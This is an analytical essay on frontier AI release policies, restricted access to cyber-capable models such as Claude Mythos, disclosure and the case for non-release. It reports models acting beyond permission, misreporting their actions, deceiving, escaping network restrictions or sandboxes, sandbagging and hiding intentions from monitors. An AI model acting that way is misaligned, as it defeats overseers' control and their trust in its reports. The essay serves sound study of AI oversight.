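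| **OpenAI** (April 2025, with the stages described in November 2026) | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Safety review, with alignment tests and monitoring | Safety review, and sufficient safeguards at the High level |
| **Google DeepMind** (September 2025) | Stronger security for the weights as dangerous abilities grow | Safety case before large-scale use, if the model could greatly speed up AI research | Safety case once the model reaches a relevant capability threshold |
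| **Meta** (February 2025) | Stop if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Restrict high-risk models to a small research team | Reduce the risk to "moderate" first |

METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of safety policies, so Anthropic's change removed something that had been normal in the industry. The other commitments also leave the company to judge what counts as "sufficient" or "moderate".

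### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* summarised the test results, first reported by the Wall Street Journal. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, added that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

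GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect. It was less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and continuing "even when it hits friction", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. For example, an agent that finds a folder locked can stop and ask for access or look for another way in. Training that rewards only finished tasks will favour looking for another way in.

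News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* called it a delay. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that the company had scrapped the release but would investigate what had made the model worse and keep refining it, perhaps for later versions of GPT-6. Kobie noted that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 by early December, so its customers waited about two months at most for a newer model.

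The decision is good evidence that testing before release can work. OpenAI found the faults before its customers did and gave up a planned launch because of them. But Jain's public remarks included no scores or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied a rule it had set in advance or made a judgement at the end.

It is also unclear how much better the previous model was. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber exercises before OpenAI released it in September. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* put the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 6.3%. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway.

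AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the results do not show how often the public version would do this. A release criterion should therefore specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with its safeguards.

### OpenAI's three-stage review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a broader process that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

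During research, the priority is to contain the model. OpenAI cuts training environments off from the live internet and limits their permissions, and automated monitors check what the models do. In August the company expected its teams to pause any activity that set off a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

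The incident of 20 September showed that stopping a training run promptly was difficult in practice. Monitors raised an alert about 15 minutes after a research model (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got round its network restrictions, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. It has since built a "control room" that can, within 35 seconds of an order, stop a research job from producing further output. OpenAI can now carry out a decision to stop faster, but people still have to make that decision in time.

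During internal deployment, OpenAI's staff can let a model use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. Containment is weaker at this stage, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring for attempts to bypass restrictions or send confidential data to unauthorised places.

External deployment adds the risk of misuse by customers. Before deciding whether to release a model externally, OpenAI prepares one report on the model's dangerous abilities and another on its safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

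Under this process, OpenAI checks a model before staff first use it for real work, but that does not mean it applies the same standard at each stage. Jain said the company wants its models to be safe internally too, but described an "extremely high bar" only for those it ships to users. A model that exceeds its permissions and misreports its actions could do serious damage if it had access to OpenAI's code. If the internal standard is lower, GPT-6.1 Astra could have met it despite these faults.

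OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, though the company treats full safety cases as a long-term goal.

### Changing the thresholds

A developer that sets its own criteria can easily change them after breaking them. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. The delay was harmless and the reason for the extension was sensible.

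The threshold for automating AI research has changed more. In 2025 Anthropic set one level at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. A new policy took effect two weeks later. Anthropic's current threshold is much higher. It applies when models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. A separate threshold covers sabotage by misaligned systems and can apply earlier.

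Even a numerical threshold can be difficult to apply. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years of normal progress in one. If normal progress improves the effective scale of training ninefold a year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold a year. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent progress is just short of double, but its confidence interval spans the threshold.

Defenders reply that developers should correct thresholds they wrote before they understood the risks. Anthropic publishes each version with a record of changes, so the public can see when it weakens a rule. Greenblatt would accept a substantially weaker commitment if the company made a clear public case that discussed the real downsides, though he thought this unlikely. Disclosure addresses the charge of secrecy, but it does not stop a company from moving a threshold whenever it becomes inconvenient.

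### What tests can miss

A test for dangerous ability becomes saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer show they are safe. Anthropic had this problem with its tests of AI research ability, and responded by publishing reports on the risk of sabotage instead of relying only on the test results. In its current policy, the company concedes that it cannot say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Developers should instead make a strong argument that their models are safe.

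A developer that argues a model is safe to release can use evidence that a fixed test would miss. But relying on such arguments weakens the main attraction of set criteria, because a developer under pressure to launch may find its own argument convincing. Anthropic accepts that people may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and favours having third parties judge developers' arguments.

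Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may do this more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it recognises an alignment test could pass and then cause harm later. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

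Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use, because a model that thinks an attack is harmless may be more willing to carry it out. AISI noted that awareness that the exercises were simulations may have affected GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. AISI still counted these attacks as failures because the model had broken its instructions.

OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set levels at which such recognition blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also advises against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, because the model could learn to hide its intentions from them. These precautions are sensible, but they work only if a model shows signs that it recognises a test.

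Even when a model behaves naturally during testing, a clean result can't rule out rare failures. If a model completes *n* independent test runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10,000 clean runs, a model that carried out a million similar tasks a day could still fail about 300 times a day. That rate may be acceptable for minor faults that a developer can correct, but not for a failure that could start a pandemic.

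Defenders of set criteria can allow for imperfect tests by requiring several kinds of evidence, leaving a wide safety margin and monitoring a model after release. Tests still find serious faults, as they did in GPT-6.1 Astra, so a failed test is a stronger reason to hold a model back than a passed test is to release it.

### What rivals do

Even if a developer's model passes every test, a competitor can release a more dangerous one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its framework's requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the adjustment does not increase the overall level of risk.

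This condition limits the damage, but judging releases by marginal risk can still lower standards. In the worked example, a rival's release made safeguards no longer worthwhile. If each developer treats the last release as its baseline, each new release may seem to add little risk while the total grows. A company can avoid this by measuring added risk against a fixed baseline. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic compares a model's help with what people could do using only the best AI models of 2023.

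More broadly, defenders want all developers to adopt the same criteria. By the start of December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared standards under which companies would prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross a set level of ability. OpenAI argued that careful companies would then no longer be at a competitive disadvantage. It suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. But Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

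The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. OpenAI was willing to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that decision did not oblige competitors to do the same.

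## The case for limited access and limited disclosure

OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra to any customer. A developer that worries about a model can instead let a few outsiders use it, or sell it widely while saying little about it. People who favour limited access think the main danger comes from who uses a model. The case for limited disclosure is that a description of a model's abilities or training can help rivals and attackers who have never used it.

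### Structured access

Toby Shevlane set out the best-known theory of restricted access in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Oxford. AI researchers traditionally put their models online with their papers so that others could check the results. But a trained model is also a working machine, and anyone who downloads it to check a claim can put it to other uses. Shevlane wrote that models circulated with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people at first treated them as scientific knowledge rather than hazardous machines.

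His alternative is called structured access. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls, and people use it remotely. They can benefit from its safe abilities while the developer blocks the dangerous ones, and they can't remove the blocks by altering the weights.

GPT-3's API was one of Shevlane's case studies. Every request to an API passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can log it and look for signs of misuse. The developer can also block some requests, limit the number of requests, give different customers different permissions, close accounts or withdraw the model.

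However, a developer can act only on misuse it notices, and monitoring reduces customers' privacy. Structured access also lets a private company decide who deserves a powerful tool. Shevlane drew on 42 interviews to describe how controls on AI research operate, but he did not try to settle who should hold this power.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic applied a strict version of structured access to a model it considered too dangerous for general sale. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement, said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

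One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Maintainers had fixed all these flaws by the time of the announcement.

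Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and some might release theirs without adequate safeguards. It therefore wanted the people who maintain important software to find and repair flaws first. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access.

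Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company hoped to sell models of this class more widely after it had tested new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

Anthropic's own staff did not have to wait. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, described heavy internal use for coding and generating data, sometimes without frequent human involvement. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for previous models. It did not consider harm through outside use, because so few customers had access. Project Glasswing did little to reduce the risk from internal use.

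Anthropic expanded access quickly, adding about 150 organisations in early June, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

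By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an initial update on the programme. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

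Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by May, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed time to design repairs.

Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives the latest count. The count covers only open-source software, so it leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products, but it includes flaws found by other Claude models.

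| Open-source findings, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models identified | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them and about 1.7% of all the possible flaws. Those patches protect only the users who install them.

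Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, judges the programme harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. That was 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had since added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its total. The ledger also marked more than 1,600 entries as duplicates.

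Maintainers have patched 12% of reported flaws, which is low. This is a better measure than comparing Garrity's 217 fixes with all the possible flaws, which gives about 0.6%. Outside firms have not reviewed most of those possible flaws, and nobody can patch a flaw before hearing about it. Anthropic's dashboard also lists nearly three times as many patches as the ledger.

He also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he could attribute to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the danger was overstated. He may be right, but a successful defence would also keep exploitation low, so this number cannot show whether he is.

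His complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic said in October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The company launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Nineteen of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine had not yet been assessed.

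Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive" rate of 94.2%, which may be consistent with Stenberg's experience. The rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, whereas 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went directly to maintainers and might contain false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will not fix. It measures whether a bug exists, so a report can count as a true positive without being worth a maintainer's time.

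Results from a public model complicate the case for limited access. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and take longer. The number of people available to fix flaws mattered at least as much as the most capable model to find them.

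### Unauthorised access

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview failed on the day the model was announced, when a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access, according to Bloomberg reporting retold in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices, which it had learned about from an earlier leak from the AI training company Mercor.

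The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access about two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 people and a probability of 0.1% each, that chance is about 95%, which supports his view.

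Lindner then claimed that China must already have had the model too. The break-in shows that the controls were weak, but it is not evidence that China had the model. The group also used the model through Anthropic's service, and there is no report that the group copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut off the group's access, but to do so promptly, the company would have had to notice the intrusion on its own.

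### Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched its successor as two products with the same weights, the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5. When a user asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the system passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

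Anthropic set its safeguards cautiously, so they would catch some harmless requests, but it expected them to intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. With these safeguards, most customers could use a more capable model without waiting for Anthropic to vet them.

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Only 18 days later, it released Fable 5. The May statement had also promised a general release in the near future, so the new safeguards may have been almost ready by then. If they were not, Anthropic accepted a risk it had previously rejected.

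Anthropic continued this arrangement with later models, apart from an interruption when US export controls cut off Mythos 5. It released Mythos 5.2 around 10 November and reported that the model was better at finding bugs and escaped from controlled environments less often (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Prices start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

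The name "Mythos" no longer reliably marks a more capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a cybersecurity test called CVE Rediscovery, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the general public, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Vetted customers mainly get fewer restrictions, so a jailbreak that reliably defeated the safeguards on Fable 5.2 would give an attacker much of what Anthropic reserves for those customers.

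Vetting has become more formal. Since 6 October, applicants have been able to request one of three levels of access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and members of Project Glasswing move to the highest level.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Authorised attacks to test systems, developing exploits | Authorised attacks to test critical systems such as power grids |
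| **Who can apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants prove their identity and confirm that they have certain security measures, which become stricter at each level. Anthropic normally retains their data to look for misuse, and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. Extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level. These controls are much more specific than those described at the launch of Project Glasswing and address some of the weaknesses behind the April break-in.

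### OpenAI's restricted cyber access

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement by giving vetted security researchers and organisations a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, so that they could hunt for bugs, study malware and reconstruct attacks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this as a two-tier system and observed that the companies were converging on the same strategy.

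In April, Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing." By September, OpenAI was reserving the most advanced cyber features of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers. He may have been right about the marketing, but his company came to accept the case for restricting such abilities.

Both companies also profit from these restrictions. They can charge selected customers for abilities that the public can't buy, and a reputation for building dangerous models may attract business. The dangers may still be real, but outsiders should want evidence for each restriction as well as for each release.

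### Who gets access

Selective access can turn an AI company into a gatekeeper for the whole security industry. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Some of the launch partners sell security products, and early access could help them build tools that smaller competitors can't match.

All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic presented the project partly as a matter of national security, arguing that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. A government outside that group could reasonably conclude that its rivals now had a tool for breaking into its systems.

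Supporters of limited access reply that these companies make software used worldwide. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in a country without access to Mythos can install the patch. The argument is weaker for software that the hospital commissioned itself, because no launch partner is responsible for fixing it.

Anthropic has also widened access for smaller defenders. In August it created a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Individual researchers and maintainers with a paid plan can now apply for Defense Access, though the higher levels remain closed to them and Anthropic still decides who gets in.

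Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work. It could choose participants by how many people their software serves, and would have less reason to favour Anthropic's customers. But a fairer selection may also be less secure, because every additional user increases the chance of a leak.

### Selling access quietly

A developer can take the opposite approach and let many people use a model while telling the public little about it. It still earns revenue and learns about faults from customers, without revealing to rivals how it trained the model or announcing to attackers that the model is good at hacking. Even the news that something is possible can help a competitor, because it shows where an expensive research effort is likely to succeed.

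OpenAI's early models show that a developer can widen access while disclosing less. In 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3's design, size and training data, but offered the model only through an API. In 2023 it sold access to GPT-4 to the public, but the technical report omitted the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. The report did include test scores and a discussion of risks.

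Developers sell models quietly more often than they argue for doing so. In public, they defend withholding particular information, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's report. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview also omits some text that could aid misuse or is commercially sensitive.

Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company announced it. This was a stronger form of quiet access, because the public was not supposed to know the model existed, but the data leak in March revealed it.

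### What customers reveal and copy

A developer that sells to the public cannot hide a model's abilities for long, because any customer can test the model on hard problems and publish the results. Even a small private trial can attract people who want to expose it. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview existed to gather information about unreleased models. A training method is easier to keep secret, because customers see only the model's answers.

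Customers can still use those answers for distillation. The training usually minimises the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the copying model gives to each token of a saved answer. This is log-perplexity again, but the examples now come from a stronger model. The copier does not need to know how the original developer produced the stronger model's abilities.

High prices alone won't prevent attempts to copy a model, because the data can cost little. Anthropic's definition of a successful attack involves roughly 10,000 transcripts. If each contained 5,000 tokens of output, the 50 million tokens would cost $2,000 at the standard price of Mythos 5.2. The copier would also pay for prompts and training, and would need a capable model to start from. The copy would be unlikely to do everything the original can.

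Developers can make copying harder by checking customers' identities, limiting their use and looking for suspicious patterns across accounts. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 does not answer requests its safeguards identify as distillation, and that it gives worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. These measures can also hinder honest researchers, and a copier can disguise its requests as ordinary work because useful answers to ordinary questions are good training data.

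If a developer sells a model without disclosing how it was built, rivals may not learn the method, but they can still copy some of the results. Limited access offers better protection, because a developer can watch 200 organisations more closely than millions of customers.

### Outside criticism and the law

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Garrity could criticise Project Glasswing because Anthropic published its totals and a ledger of findings. If the company had sold the model quietly, outsiders would have known much less about the false alarms and slow repairs. Customers also can't take precautions against a model's faults if they don't know about them.

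Silence would also have deprived other defenders of a warning. According to Anthropic, the Glasswing announcement led many organisations to check their own software with models already on sale. This is a strong reason for a developer to disclose that a capability exists when others will soon have it, even if the developer withholds the model.

A developer can sometimes commit to a claim publicly without revealing dangerous details. When Anthropic finds a software flaw, it can publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file that describes the flaw. After maintainers have had time to fix it, Anthropic publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the description hasn't changed. Developers could do the same with test results they want to keep private for a while. But the public can't learn anything about the finding from the hash until the developer releases the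 file, and even then the hash doesn't prove that the finding was correct.

Another compromise is to show the full evidence to a few outsiders. Anthropic planned to give some external reviewers the text it had removed from its Mythos report and ask them whether the removals were appropriate. This helps if the reviewers are independent and can publish their disagreement, but it does not let other experts find problems that the reviewers missed.

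Some laws now require developers to disclose at least some information about their models. California requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they make a new model available to others, and the biggest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data, and to give more detailed technical documents to regulators on request and to businesses that build on the models.

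A developer can therefore sell a powerful model without publishing its size, architecture, training method or log-perplexity. OpenAI could still withhold most of the technical details it kept secret about GPT-4 today. California's law also exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, which allows private trials. Developers of models below the law's computing threshold can sell access without filing a report.

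## The case that no release is better than any release

Only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview at first, but people outside them still gained access on the day Anthropic announced it. Some people conclude that a developer should let nobody else use a model it considers dangerous, not even vetted partners. The developer could keep studying the model, but it would not sell access to it and would reveal little about it. Some of the arguments for this view are much stronger than others.

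### What a release gives to rivals

Until a developer sells or announces a new kind of model, its rivals don't know whether the idea behind it works. Suppose a rival is considering a project that would cost $1 billion and earn $3 billion if it succeeded. The project is worth funding only if its chance of success is above one in three. If the rival puts that chance at 20%, it will spend the money elsewhere. If the developer then launches a similar model, the rival might raise its estimate to 60% and go ahead. Investors make the same calculation, so a successful launch can draw money to the whole field, including companies that take less care.

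Restricting access is not enough to answer this argument, which is about information. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* points out that restricting a model and publicising it are separate choices. Anthropic did both with Mythos Preview and, in the newsletter's view, won moral credit as well as commercial prestige. Rivals that had never used the model still learned that an AI system could find thousands of serious software flaws.

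A released model can also help rivals with their own AI research. In 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its rule against using Claude to build competing products by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that its use of Claude was normal in the industry. Anthropic still allowed OpenAI access for evaluation and safety work.

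The dispute shows that a leading laboratory had a use for a rival's model, but not how much the model sped up its work. If a public model made research at other companies 30% faster, they would do in a year what would otherwise take nearly 16 months. They could also train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. But a rival with an equally good model of its own gains little from someone else's, so this argument matters most for a developer that is well ahead.

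### Irreversible misuse and the pressure to launch

If somebody makes a pathogen with a model's help, the developer can't undo that by withdrawing the model from sale. The worse the possible harm, the better the safeguards have to be. In the earlier worked example, safeguards had to stop more than 55% of attacks to justify a release. If an attack did 100 times as much harm, they would have to stop more than 99.5%. Testing could hardly establish such a rate, because attackers invent new methods after the tests are over. This is a good reason to withhold a model, but only if the model could enable an attack on that scale.

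Another argument is that once a developer sells a model, customers compare it with competing models, and the developer needs a new one to keep them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, says that developers have only a few months after a release before competition reduces their profit margins (quoted in Willison, 2026). Every week of delay uses up part of that time. Ball was objecting to limits on release, but the pressure he describes is what supporters of non-release want developers to avoid.

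In February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made survival harder, according to Savine's *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*. Four days earlier, Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's research on safeguards, had resigned. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. These remarks suggest that good intentions are difficult to maintain in a company that depends on sales, though neither shows that a particular launch was unsafe.

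### Models abler than their overseers

Safeguards depend on a person or another system recognising bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares people overseeing a far more capable model to chess novices, who can't reliably spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The overseers may approve a harmful plan because they don't understand it. Passing a safety test would then be weak evidence that the model is safe, since a model that had fooled its testers would also pass.

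Anthropic's essay also describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people. It concludes that in this case developers must not build or deploy very advanced AI. It adds that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until such systems exist.

Under this argument, no test result could justify releasing a sufficiently capable model. But such a model could also deceive the developer's own staff, so keeping it inside the company would not make it safe. Someone who fully accepts the argument therefore has a reason to oppose building the model at all.

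### Organisations that have held work back

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the idea to research before it had any powerful model to withhold. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep its new results private by default. The institute was looking for a method that people could understand and direct from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors.

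MIRI worried that such insights might also help others build more capable AI. It also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each new idea was safe to publish. Anna Salamon, a board member whom Soares quotes, recalled that MIRI had earlier "paranoidly" checked its theory of logical induction for danger before publishing it. She noted that the theory, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, involved no practical engineering.

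In December 2020 MIRI said that this line of research had largely failed. Outsiders had seen few of the details, so they could not check that judgement or learn much from the attempt. Secrecy may have prevented some harm, but people outside MIRI cannot tell whether it did.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) tried to turn the same concern into rules. An infohazard is information that could cause harm if it spreads. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, included information that would bring AGI sooner. Its policy assigned each project a level of secrecy and made particular people responsible for deciding who could know about it. The policy is clearer about who decides than about how to tell a dangerous idea from a harmless one. It applied to information, and Conjecture still sold a speech transcription tool the following year.

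Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company also generally avoided publishing research that would make AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It launched Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

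In *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the company's account of its strategy unpersuasive. He complained that it ignored the strong incentives for founders, funders and staff to go faster, and did not explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. Later events support the first complaint. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than any competitor's model. Some people who had spoken to the company's leaders in its early years thought it had promised to release only second-best models. At least one Anthropic employee disputes that it made such a promise.

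Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, planning to release no product before a safe superintelligence. They said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change if superintelligence took a long time, and that letting people see powerful AI at work had value. Even if the company built superintelligence without releasing earlier products, he expected to release it gradually.

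None of these organisations held that a developer should never release anything. MIRI allowed exceptions when publishing a result would help safety, Anthropic waited for competitors, and Safe Superintelligence planned to wait for a technical solution.

### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The claim that some models may never be fit for release became prominent on 24 November 2026, when Axios published Mills's report. The headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", but in the text Mills makes the weaker claim that many employees no longer believe their companies can release them safely. Some people Mills cites think researchers can solve the problem. One researcher feared that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

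Besides purely internal use and an end to training, these sources describe an option in which the companies keep the models but sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* describes this as release to a limited group of business and research users. This would not strictly be non-release, because outsiders' requests would still reach the model.

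Selling only products could also suit the companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that laboratories may earn more from products made with their best models than from the models themselves. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether a company was withholding a model out of caution or for commercial reasons.

OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the Axios report contains no reply from executives to the employees' fear that they will put profit before safety.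 Unwire.hk reports that neither company has formally decided to stop releasing models.

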